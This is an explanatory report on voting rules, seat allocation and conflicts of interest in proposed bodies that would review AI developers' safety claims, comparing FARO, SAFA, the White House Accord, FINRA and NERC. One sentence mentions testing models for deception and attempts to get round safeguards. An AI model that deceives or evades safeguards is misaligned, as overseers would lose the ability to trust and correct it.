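# Voting rules and conflicts of interest in bodies that review AI developers' safety claims

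## What the review bodies would do, and who has proposed them

Companies that build advanced AI models still largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. In 2026, US government officials and several of these companies proposed outside checks on these decisions. Most of the plans rely on a shared review body, a standing organisation of several parties that judges developers' safety claims or their compliance with safety rules. In many of the plans, the companies under review would pay for the body, and in some they would also sit on its board.

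Suppose a developer finishes a new model and tells the review body that the model is safe to release. The body has thirty days to accept or reject this claim. Its members are an employee of the developer, employees of two rival companies and several outside experts. The developer wants approval, since every week of delay costs it sales. One rival would gain from a delay. The other expects to bring a similar model next month, with similar evidence, and would like the body to be lenient now. The outside experts have no stake in the decision, but they know the model mainly from the files the developer gave them.

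### Safety claims and safety cases

A safety claim is a developer's statement, with supporting evidence, that a model or practice keeps a stated risk below a stated level. "Our model is safe" is too vague to count. A developer comes much closer with a claim that a reviewer could refute by experiment, for example that no more than one in a hundred untrained testers can use the model, with its safeguards on, to complete the main steps in growing a dangerous virus.

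A safety case is the full written argument behind such a claim. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling have long written them. Each usually has a main claim, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for those smaller claims. In the virus example, the developer might argue that the model's laboratory advice is often wrong, that filters block most dangerous requests, and that staff notice and ban users who keep trying. Reviewers would look for weak steps in this argument. They might ask how hard the testers tried to get round the filters, or whether the tested version is the one customers will get.

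The evidence often will not settle whether a developer's safety claim is right. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable ones. Models reach the top of the standard tests, results come without a stated margin of uncertainty, and a certificate issued one day proves little about a system that its developer keeps changing. Decisions therefore depend a good deal on the judgement of the people who vote, and who sits on the board matters much more than it would if tests gave clear answers.

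### Four kinds of decision

A review body may write rules, judge a claim, impose a sanction or choose its own members. A developer member, a member who works for a reviewed company or was chosen by one, has a different interest in each of these tasks.

Rules are written before any particular case arises, and they settle what developers must test, what they must report and which models count as frontier models. All developers would like rules that are cheap to follow, though a large company may also welcome expensive ones that a smaller competitor cannot afford. When the body judges a claim, by contrast, it is judging a single company. That company's representative is close to judging their own case, and its rivals have the mixed motives described in the example above.

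A sanction might be a fine, a public censure, a suspension or a refusal to let a model go on sale. Members who are willing to call a safety case weak may still hesitate to vote for a penalty that their own employer could face next. The choice of members affects every later vote. Members can also make that choice indirectly. If every company with a frontier model gets a seat, the people who define "frontier" decide which companies belong.

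### Conflict of interest, capture and collusion

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge on behalf of others and also have a personal or company interest in the result. The conflict comes from the person's position, so it exists even if their judgement is fair. Many bodies therefore reserve some seats for independent members, who have no material business ties, as defined in the body's rules, to a reviewed company.

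A review body is captured when, as a whole, it serves the parties it reviews instead of the public it exists to protect. Staff who came from the industry, hope to return to it and see only its evidence can bring this about without taking bribes or acting dishonestly. Collusion is an agreement, spoken or tacit, by which members or reviewers trade leniency or favours. For example, one company's representative passes a rival's model this month and expects the same in return next month. Independent members can prevent capture if there are enough of them to outvote conflicted members, but even a board with no conflicted members can be captured if it depends on the companies for its money and data.

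Developers hold most of the knowledge needed to judge safety claims, so a board that excluded them to avoid conflicts of interest might not understand what it was judging. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe that people able to test frontier models properly increasingly work in the private sector, and that outsiders get access to a model only at its developer's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. The National Law Review makes the same point about technical knowledge, and adds that a company may have enormous financial reasons to release a model quickly even when testing has found unresolved risks. A board dominated by developers would therefore be judging claims whose acceptance benefits its own members. A Council on Foreign Relations publication cites credit ratings as a precedent. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, an arrangement that undermined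 public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

### Plans for a regulator under federal oversight

Most of the 2026 plans borrow from the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Some SROs operate under a supervising agency, a government agency that can approve, change or override their decisions. Nearly everyone cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and has more public than industry governors on its board.

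None of the five plans comes with a published rule on how many votes a decision would need.

| Plan | Seats | Money | Sanctions | Supervising agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARO (Google, June) | Independent directors and industry representatives; numbers unpublished | Industry | Unpublished | A federal department, perhaps Commerce, Treasury or Energy |
| Frontier AI Standards Body (Hassabis, July) | To include independent experts and open-source representatives; numbers unpublished | Mostly industry | Later on, no US release for a model that fails | Federal; agency not named |
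| Treasury-backed regulator (July) | Unpublished | Unclear | Unpublished | SEC |
| SAFA (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, September) | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | None |
| White House Accord (September) | No shared board; a committee of each company's own directors | Each company hires its own auditor | None | None |

Google made the first proposal on 25 June, when Walker (2026), the company's president of global affairs, presented a white paper calling for an independent, federally overseen and industry-backed organisation to set safety standards. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) names it the frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Every company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Frontier models could at first be identified by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations,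 until the National Institute of Standards and Technology or FARO developed a standard based on what a model can do. FARO might therefore end up setting the criterion for its own membership.

In its early years, FARO would deal with fairly limited safety claims. Each developer would publish its own framework, setting out levels of risk and the precautions for each. Once a year, an independent auditor under contract to the developer would check whether the company had followed that framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards. The audits would cover procedure, and auditors would check models against substantive standards only after FARO had adopted them. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would then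 go to FARO in confidence.

Google proposes a board of independent directors and industry representatives. Both groups would balance safety and security against "the need for bold innovation and speed to market". The precedents Google lists do not show which group would hold the majority. They include FINRA, where brokerage firms elect some of the governors, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, where the SEC appoints every member.

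A critic argued in Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that Google was helping to decide what counts as an AI problem by reserving the special regulator for the most advanced models and leaving the rest largely to existing law. Google's paper does recommend separate measures on children's safety, privacy and other everyday harms, but these harms would be outside the review body's remit. Even a board that votes independently every time can be working through an agenda set by a company it reviews.

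Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a second plan from the same corporate group on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a federally overseen Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). His plan relies more on direct testing than Google's does. Developers would at first hand over their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Once the procedure had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

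Loss of the American market is the clearest sanction in any of the five plans. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. That decision would be far more serious than failing one model, and he does not say who would make it or by what majority.

Some press coverage made Hassabis's proposed board sound more independent than he did. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Claims Journal, described a board of independent technical experts that would review the models. Hassabis wrote only that the board "includes" such experts, along with open-source representatives, which sets no limit on the number of members from developers. He also expects developers to be consulted on the first tests, so the body would at first depend on the companies under review for advice on how to test them. Later it would build its own tests and keep them from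 the developers so that nobody could tune a model to pass them.

Fortune (2026) reported friendly reactions from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and even David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who has generally opposed anything like licensing. Rivals can agree on such an outline fairly easily while its membership and voting rules are still undecided.

Three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a government plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the report in Claims Journal, the plan responded to complaints about improvised federal action. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to one of its own at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had gone too far. The plan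 would give Wall Street firms, which worry about AI's cybersecurity risks, a larger role in setting safety standards with the AI companies. Large customers would then have a say beside the developers, and their interest in secure models would offset some of the developers' influence, though only on a narrow set of issues. The plan was still under deliberation, and Bloomberg could not establish what tests the regulator would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

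### The companies' own authority

The federal route then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In a fuller Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 (2026) attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

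The three companies already shared an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft to work on frontier safety and common standards. The Forum issues guidelines but does not rule on whether a member may release a model. The new body they had in mind would have more power to act. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

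According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests some models. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many open-source developers, but SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment, and could include these developers later.

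The list of possible leaders shows how hard it may be to say who is independent. The working group discussed several people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, who had advised the Trump and Biden White Houses respectively, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies were already approaching Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 cautions that some people on the list had heard nothing. Two candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who runs the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's testing office and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but SAFA might have to accredit METR, and the foundation controls OpenAI, one of the companies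 that SAFA would review.

Competitors were quick to object. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but disputed who should write them and who may take part. SAFA's founders have not publicly answered that objection. Stan found that SAFA's enforcement powers were still undefined in late September, and as of early December 2026 no charter, bylaws or official launch announcement appears to be public.

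### The White House Accord

The latest of the five plans, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not include a shared body. President Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for his company xAI, and Huang. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

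Each signer of the Accord promised four layers of control at its own company. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and behavior, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which is the closest the Accord comes to creating a review body.

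This arrangement moves the conflict of interest inside the company. The company picks and pays the auditor, who reports to the company's own directors. The National Law Review notes that the Accord does not define an independent auditor, set qualifications or test methods for auditors, or require their findings to be published. It also does not provide for penalties or a supervising agency. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

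The deadlines came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The promise about directors is softer. In the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes, each company "will aim" to have its independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company can meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

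Amodei, one of the signers, has since asked for more. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for common safety standards across the industry and warned that some forms of coordination between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined legislation that would cover risk assessment, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers working inside a company with access like that of its staff. Trump has said that he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

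## How seats are allotted and filled

In their plans, the developers promise a mix of industry and independent members but do not set the number of each. Mark Thomas, a recent graduate of Harvard Law School, has made more detailed proposals for allotting seats in two articles for Lawfare, a site on law and national security. In April 2026 he wanted to give every company a seat, but by the end of July he preferred elections.

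### A seat for each company

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a law requiring every frontier developer to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. Each member company would hold one board seat, alongside independent directors subject to the supervising agency's approval. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen member companies, while FINRA has more than 3,000.

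Founding companies can agree to this fairly easily because each gets a vote. A small developer gains the most, since its vote counts as much as Google's. Companies below the membership threshold get no vote on rules they may have to follow once they grow. Users and people whom an accident might harm depend entirely on the independent directors to represent them.

Independent directors could lose their majority without any change in the rules, though. Suppose a board has eight of them and seven developer members. If two more companies reach the frontier and take seats, developers will hold nine of the seventeen. Adding an independent seat for every new company would prevent this, but the board would become very large. With twelve companies and two more independents than developers, it would have 26 members before counting a chief executive, which is above FINRA's limit of 25.

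A company that appoints a director can also replace one who votes against its wishes, so directors have good reason to favour rules that suit their employers. For example, a director from a developer with strong filters against biological misuse but weak protection against hacking might vote for strict biology tests and lenient security tests.

### Elected industry seats

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) prefers elections because they would limit the board's size and discourage rules that favour a single company. All member developers would together elect a smaller number of industry governors (FINRA's term for board members). A candidate who needs rivals' votes cannot campaign on rules that hurt those rivals. Thomas accepts that each founding company may need its own seat at first for political reasons, but he would have the law switch to elections once membership passed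 a set number.

Thomas does not describe how the companies would vote, which affects who wins the seats. If twelve companies fill five seats and each may vote for five candidates, seven companies that agree on a list can win every seat. The other five would probably be the smaller and newer developers, whose interests Thomas wants the membership rules to protect. Some large AI companies also own shares in others, which would make it easier for them to agree on a list.

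FINRA reduces this risk by having firms vote only within their own size class. Of its ten industry seats, small brokerage firms elect three, mid-size firms one and large firms three. The board appoints the other three industry governors, who represent particular kinds of business. A candidate the nominating committee passes over can still get on the ballot with the support of 3% of eligible firms. An AI body could copy the size classes, but with a dozen members each class would be tiny. If only three companies counted as small developers, two of them could choose the group's representative.

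### Independent members, and who counts as one

Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than industry. He expects the independent governors to resist capture, voting blocs among companies that own parts of one another, and political meddling by the supervising agency. His model is FINRA, where he counts 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

FINRA's margin has since narrowed. In August 2026 its governance page listed 22 seats: 11 public, 10 industry and one for the chief executive. A month earlier it had listed 23, 12 of them public. In 2017 there were 13 public governors, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Board Rife With Conflicts* (2017). Under FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation*, the board decides how many public governors it has, as long as they outnumber the industry governors. Eleven satisfies that rule but is only half the board, so the vote is tied if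 the chief executive sides with industry. The chair, Scott Curtis, is an industry governor and the chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial.

FINRA defines a public governor mainly by exclusion. A public governor may not be the chief executive or an industry governor, and may have no "material business relationship" with a brokerage firm or an SRO, apart from serving an SRO as a public director. Governors count as industry if they work for a brokerage firm, control one, or sit on its board other than as an independent director, or if they did so in the past year. Those who work for an SRO or advise one also count as industry. Someone who leaves a brokerage firm can therefore become a public governor a year later if no material business relationship remains. FINRA's corporate secretary collects information from each nominee and certifies the nominee's category.

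In 2017, Andrew Stoltmann and Benjamin Edwards pointed out in *FINRA Governance Review* that the by-laws do not explain what makes a relationship material. They also found that many public governors had joined the board after long careers on Wall Street, and that few were known mainly as advocates for investors. Edwards is a law professor. Stoltmann was then president of PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, so he had an interest in a stricter FINRA.

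Stoltmann and Edwards's main example was William Heyman, who chaired FINRA's board in 2017 as a public governor. He had first joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. The predecessor listed him as "non-industry" in 2005 and as "public" in 2006, although he worked for the insurer Travelers throughout. He was also a director of a bank that owned a FINRA member firm. The case shows how far a self-regulator can stretch its own definition of independence, though it doesn't show that Heyman voted in the industry's favour. Stoltmann and Edwards add that the SEC had told government auditors that it checked the make-up of FINRA's board but had not examined conflicts of interest in FINRA's governance.

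Today's public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, two former directors of the SEC division that oversees trading, and the general counsel of the Texas teachers' pension fund. They understand the business, and the pension fund's lawyer also knows it from the customers' side.

An AI body that copied FINRA's definition could appoint a developer's former head of safety a year after they left. That person might still own shares in the company, and the phrase "material business relationship" leaves it unclear whether this would disqualify them. The rules could instead name the ties that disqualify a candidate, such as shares, consulting fees, research grants and a spouse's job, and require a longer gap between leaving a developer and joining the body. These rules would leave fewer candidates,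 since many of the people who can test frontier models work for developers.

Governors without ties to a developer are much easier to find if they do not have to be technical experts. Thomas proposes that the body's staff draft rules, run tests and carry out audits, while governors approve the rules and settle disputes. Governors would need to understand AI, but he thinks judgement, political skill and a readiness to challenge companies matter more than academic eminence. He compares the right candidate to an activist investor. A body organised this way could recruit retired judges, accident investigators or bank supervisors.

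### Approval by both groups

Thomas's method for choosing independent governors has three steps. A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes a candidate to the full board. The candidate then needs a majority of the industry governors and, separately, a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency can veto anyone who passes. (Elsewhere in the article Thomas lists confirming the board among the agency's main functions, but here he says that it need not confirm anyone.)

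He argues that approval from both sides is the most reliable way to find independent people whom the industry respects. The rule stops the companies from filling the independent seats with friends, because the sitting independents can refuse them, and stops the agency from choosing political allies, because it can only reject candidates. A governor approved by both sides is also in a strong position when a developer complains that a decision was biased.

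The rule also gives industry a veto. On a board with five industry governors and seven independents, any three industry governors can block a candidate, even if the other nine governors support that person. They would have most reason to block someone known for strictness. The veto might never appear in the minutes, since a nominating committee that expected one would probably propose someone more lenient.

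Industry also has more influence over who sits on the board. Industry governors help choose the independents, but the independents have no say over who fills the industry seats.

Vacancies could end the independents' majority. If three of the seven independents finish their terms and industry refuses every replacement, the board would have four independents and five industry governors. Thomas sets out no procedure for this deadlock. One remedy is to let governors stay on until their successors take over, as FINRA did when it staggered its board's terms after its creation in 2007. If industry then refused candidates, the existing independents would stay in place. Another remedy is to let the sitting independents fill a seat alone after industry has refused two qualified candidates.

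With a rule like this, requiring both groups to approve candidates would probably produce a board of respected moderates, which may be good enough. Without one, the industry governors could take control of the board by refusing candidates.

### Separate chambers for different interests

A body can have voting groups besides developers and independents. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the SRO for the US power grid, divides voters on its technical standards into ten segments, including transmission owners, power generators, regional grid operators, large and small electricity customers, and government bodies. Companies and other bodies join a pool to vote on a proposed standard, and NERC weights the result by segment. NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) gives an invented case of a pool with 250 transmission owners, ten grid operators and one large customer.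 If all votes counted equally, the transmission owners could decide the result alone. A standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass, and three-quarters of the pool must return a ballot.

Each segment elects two members to the committee that manages the drafting of standards, as NERC's *Nominations and Elections* explains. This committee reports to a board of trustees. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) lists 12 trustees, including the chief executive, and an agenda item on cutting the total to 11. The industry contributes its knowledge and votes during drafting, but the trustees, who do not represent companies, decide whether to adopt a standard.

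Industry still has a large part in choosing these people. Under NERC's *Governance Guidelines* (2022), the Member Representatives Committee, whose members come from different parts of the electricity sector, elects the trustees. Candidates must first be approved by a nominating committee, which under NERC's *Board of Trustees Nominating Committee Mandate* (2022) consists of independent trustees who are not up for re-election and at least three people from the Member Representatives Committee. Both groups thus have a say, much as in Thomas's plan, but the members' committee holds the final vote.

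This is less risky for electricity than it would be for AI. The members' side includes customers, who suffer when the power fails, and a blackout at one company can spread to its neighbours. An electorate of only AI developers would include nobody whose main interest was careful testing. The Treasury's idea of involving Wall Street firms in setting standards would add at least one such group.

Voting by segment can be slow. Texas RE, a regional grid body, records that one proposed standard, MOD-026-2, failed with 26% in favour and failed again months later with 44%. The industry also rejected a cold-weather standard twice, according to RTO Insider's *Standards Committee Authorizes Shortened Ballots*. *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NERC's trustees accepted plans in February 2026 for simpler ballots and a faster route for urgent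 standards. The trustees can also issue an alert instead of a standard, which doesn't require an industry ballot. In April they approved an alert setting out essential steps for dealing with data centres and other large computing loads, which had been disconnecting from the grid unexpectedly. An AI body would need a similar power to act without a ballot, since developers can release several models in the time two failed ballots take.

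AI developers would also be hard to sort into segments. Google builds models, rents out computing power and uses AI in its own products, so it could claim a place among developers, cloud companies and large customers. A Google employee already sits on NERC's main technical committee, in a seat for large electricity customers. ReliabilityFirst, a regional grid body, reserves eight board seats for different industry sectors. Its *Notice of Industry Sector Elections* (2025) includes a useful rule that no two directors may work for the same member or its affiliates, which prevents one company from holding several seats. Its independent directors must have no ties to any member, but the industry sectors still elect them.

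Another regional body, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, follows the principle that no two sectors may control a compliance hearing and no single sector may veto its outcome, according to Law Insider's *Regional Hearing of Compliance Matters*. Thomas's approval rule would violate the second part of that principle, because industry alone could block an appointment. An AI body with four or five segments could prevent any single group from having a veto by requiring candidates to win support from most of the segments.

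### Boards without developers

Some proposals keep developers off the board altogether. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gives the basic reason in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. The group wants developers' expertise to inform the rules but would leave the final decision to the government.

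In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a private body with five to seven seats. One member each would come from AI safety research, institutional investment, law or supervision, an industry that uses AI, and public health or another field with long experience of holding people to account. No laboratory or investment fund that the body judges could have a seat. The members would choose their own chair.

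This board's job would be much easier than judging a safety case. It would read each developer's public account of who inside and outside the company can stop a dangerous project, and publish a verdict on whether the account named a person, a date, a number and a tested way of stopping. It would not test models or certify them as safe. A lawyer or a public health official can review these accounts well without having trained a model, so the proposal is weak evidence that a board without developers could judge a technical claim.

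The investor's seat may be the hardest to fill. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the large funds to answer the same questions as the laboratories, and they note that these funds own shares in nearly every large company. An investor would be independent if the body did not judge their fund and the fund had no money in AI, but such investors are uncommon.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would let companies advise the panel but not vote on its main committee. The committee's 15 to 20 experts could not have a current job or significant paid consulting work with industry or government, though former employees would be eligible. Large and small developers would sit on an advisory council with companies that use AI, and civil society would have a separate council. Each council would meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts, and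 it could add a footnote to the annual report by unanimous agreement. Each working group of 15 to 20 could include up to three experts with industry or civil society ties.

This arrangement gives the committee much of what companies know while keeping their employees out of its decisions. Companies can still influence it by choosing what to disclose, and the committee cannot offer them a vote in return for candour. Excluding developers also does not protect the committee from other parties with an interest in its findings, such as governments, which would have a good deal of power. A council of 40 states would approve the experts and could change the wording of their report by a two-thirds vote.

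### Terms, removal and later jobs

Independent members are of little use if someone can dismiss them for an unwelcome vote, or if they hope for a job with a company they judge. The designs differ considerably on both points.

| Design | Term | Who can remove a member | People who used to work in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Three years, at most two terms in a row | Two-thirds of the governors in office | Can be public governors after one year |
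| Thomas, July | More than four years, staggered | Only the board; majority not stated | No waiting period stated |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Three years | A majority of the other members | No waiting period stated |
| Morse and colleagues | Two years, renewable | Not stated | Eligible at once |

Thomas chose terms of more than four years so that they would outlast a presidency. He writes that after the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. A private board would therefore be better protected from politics than the agency supervising it, because only board members could remove a colleague. Staggered terms would stop one president, or one group of companies, from replacing the whole board at once.

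If a simple majority could remove members from a board of five industry governors and seven independents, the industry governors would need only two independents to help them dismiss an outspoken colleague. FINRA's two-thirds rule makes this harder, but it also lets the ten industry governors protect one another from removal. Under a separate FINRA procedure, a majority of the other governors can immediately end a public governor's term if that person acquires industry ties and the board no longer has the required balance.

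Renewable terms give members a reason to please whoever reappoints them. Thomas does not say whether his plan would allow second terms, but if it did, the industry governors would be among those deciding on reappointment. A single term of five or six years would avoid the problem.

Jobs that members take after leaving the board are harder to control. FINRA's one-year test covers only members' work before they joined, but a member who expects a well-paid job at a developer next year has as strong a conflict as one who left such a job last year. Rosenbacke and colleagues call for a cooling-off period before supervisors stationed inside a laboratory can go on its payroll, but do not say how long it should be. The same rule could cover board members. The period would have to be long enough to matter, and members would need enough pay to make up for lost earnings, since Thomas puts the going rate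 for a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year.

### Foreign and open-weight developers

Thomas would start with Google's membership threshold of 10²⁶ operations but let only the supervising agency, not existing members, change it. The agency could also add individual companies that had clearly organized themselves to avoid membership.

Foreign developers would have to follow the body's rules in the United States but would have no vote or seat. Thomas's main reasons are that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests and that Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American rules. He points out that foreign companies already list their shares on US exchanges under rules they did not write.

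His argument is convincing for a Chinese laboratory but weaker for a Canadian one such as Cohere. The body would have to certify that a foreign closed-weight model met the rules before American businesses could use it, and Cohere's American competitors would help write those rules. A seat on an advisory council like the one in the UN plan would let Cohere object on the record without giving it a vote or access to classified tests.

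Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would fall outside the body. The supervising agency would write the rules for them and could keep a register of approved models, tested at public expense. This would leave open-weight developers unrepresented on the board, but it would also stop competitors that sell access to closed models from writing the rules for free alternatives. Thomas does not settle how to treat an American company that releases a model's weights and also crosses the 10²⁶ threshold. Hassabis, by contrast, would put open-source representatives on the board.

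### The first board

There are no sitting members yet to approve the first independent members. Whoever chooses them has a lasting influence, since they help select later ones. Thomas suggests that Congress could either name the first independents in the law or set up a selection committee of industry, the supervising agency, civil society and political representatives. He does not say how many votes each group would have, so the dispute over seats would start there. Rosenbacke and colleagues give no procedure for choosing their first members.

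FINRA was formed in 2007, when two self-regulators merged their oversight of brokers. Under the by-laws, each appointed five public governors, and they jointly appointed one more. The Massachusetts securities regulator objected at the time that the industry should not choose investors' representatives. It wanted groups such as the Consumer Federation of America and the American Association of Retired Persons to help choose them, Stoltmann and Edwards report, but FINRA's board still appoints its public governors.

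SAFA's three founders, too, will pick the first people who are supposed to be independent of them, unless they hand that choice to someone else.

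## Voting thresholds and the size of a blocking coalition

Independent members can hold most of the seats on a board and still be unable to punish a developer if the threshold, the number of votes a decision needs to pass, is too high. For example, a hypothetical board with 13 seats, six for developers and seven for independents, is voting on whether to fine a company for breaking a safety rule.

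### How many members can block

If a board has n members with one vote each and a decision needs q votes, any n − q + 1 members can block it by withholding their votes, because at most q − 1 members are left to vote yes. The blockers do not have to agree on anything else. If the rules count the threshold against all seats, an abstention or an empty seat has the same effect as a no vote.

On a 13-member body, a simple majority is seven votes, and blocking a decision also takes seven members. The six developers are one short of that, so if all seven independents agree, they can fine a company over the objections of every developer. A two-thirds rule requires nine votes, which lets five members block. Five developers could then stop any sanction without help from the independents, and the sixth could vote for it without causing it to pass.

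| Rule | Votes needed, of 13 | Members who can block | Independents needed to stop six developers from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Three-fifths | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Two-thirds | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| Three-quarters | 10 | 4 | 18 |
| Unanimity | 13 | 1 | No number is enough |

In the last column, the board can grow. Developers who vote together cannot block a decision if there are at least q independents. When the threshold is a fraction t of all seats, this requires at least t/(1 − t) independents for every developer. At two-thirds, the board needs two independents per developer, so a board with six developers needs 12 independents, or 18 seats in all. At three-quarters, it needs three per developer, or 24 seats in all. A two-thirds rule gives the developers a veto on a board of seven independents and six developers, though it may sound moderate when a developer proposes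 it as a safeguard against hasty penalties.

The small lead that Thomas would give independents does not stop industry members from blocking decisions under a two-thirds rule. On a 12 to 10 board like the one he takes as his model, a decision needs 15 votes, so eight members can block it. The ten industry governors could do so with two votes to spare, and the 12 independents would need three of them to change sides. Independents with a two-seat lead can reach two-thirds on their own only if industry has no more than two seats, and those with a three-seat lead only if it has no more than three.

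Even under a simple majority, it matters whether independents hold two or three more seats than industry. With 12 independents and ten industry governors, a majority is 12, so every independent has to turn up and agree. If one is ill or unconvinced, the industry governors can defeat the motion. With 13 independents and ten industry governors, a majority is still 12, so the independents can lose one vote and still pass the motion. Recusal changes these sums, because a member who steps aside may lower both the number of voting members (n) and the number of votes required (q).

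Thomas's rule for appointing independents, which requires a majority of each group, would work badly for sanctions, and he does not propose it for them. On the 13-seat board, a fine would need the votes of four of the six developers and four of the seven independents, so any three developers could block it. A fine could pass with eight votes but fail with ten if only three came from developers. A weaker version might require the support of just two developers. Five developers would then have to refuse to block a fine, so one company and a couple of allies could not do it.

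Higher thresholds also make every kind of decision rarer. If each of the 13 members were as likely to vote yes as no, a motion would pass half the time at seven votes, 13% of the time at nine and 5% at ten. According to a review of voting in international bodies, *lit review of some international organisations*, a higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach, because more members must agree, but lowers the risk of exploitation, because the winners can outvote fewer members.

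### What happens when a vote fails

A high threshold favours whatever happens if the vote fails. If the board's vote on a fine fails, the developer isn't fined, and if its vote to let a model go on sale fails, the model stays off the market. The two-thirds rule therefore lets five developers block a fine, but it also lets five independents block a release. To approve a release, the six developers would need the votes of three independents, compared with only one under a simple majority.

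A body that wanted to be strict could require a simple majority to punish and two-thirds to approve. Once the tests in Hassabis's plan became compulsory, a deadlock over whether a model had passed would keep it off the US market, though it probably wouldn't during the earlier voluntary period. Under a reverse voting rule, a penalty takes effect unless enough members vote against it, so a deadlock over sanctions also leads to the stricter outcome.

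### Wrongful penalties and missed violations

A board can err by punishing a developer whose safety claim was sound or by letting an unsound claim pass. Making one error less likely usually makes the other more likely, and the voting threshold determines the balance between them.

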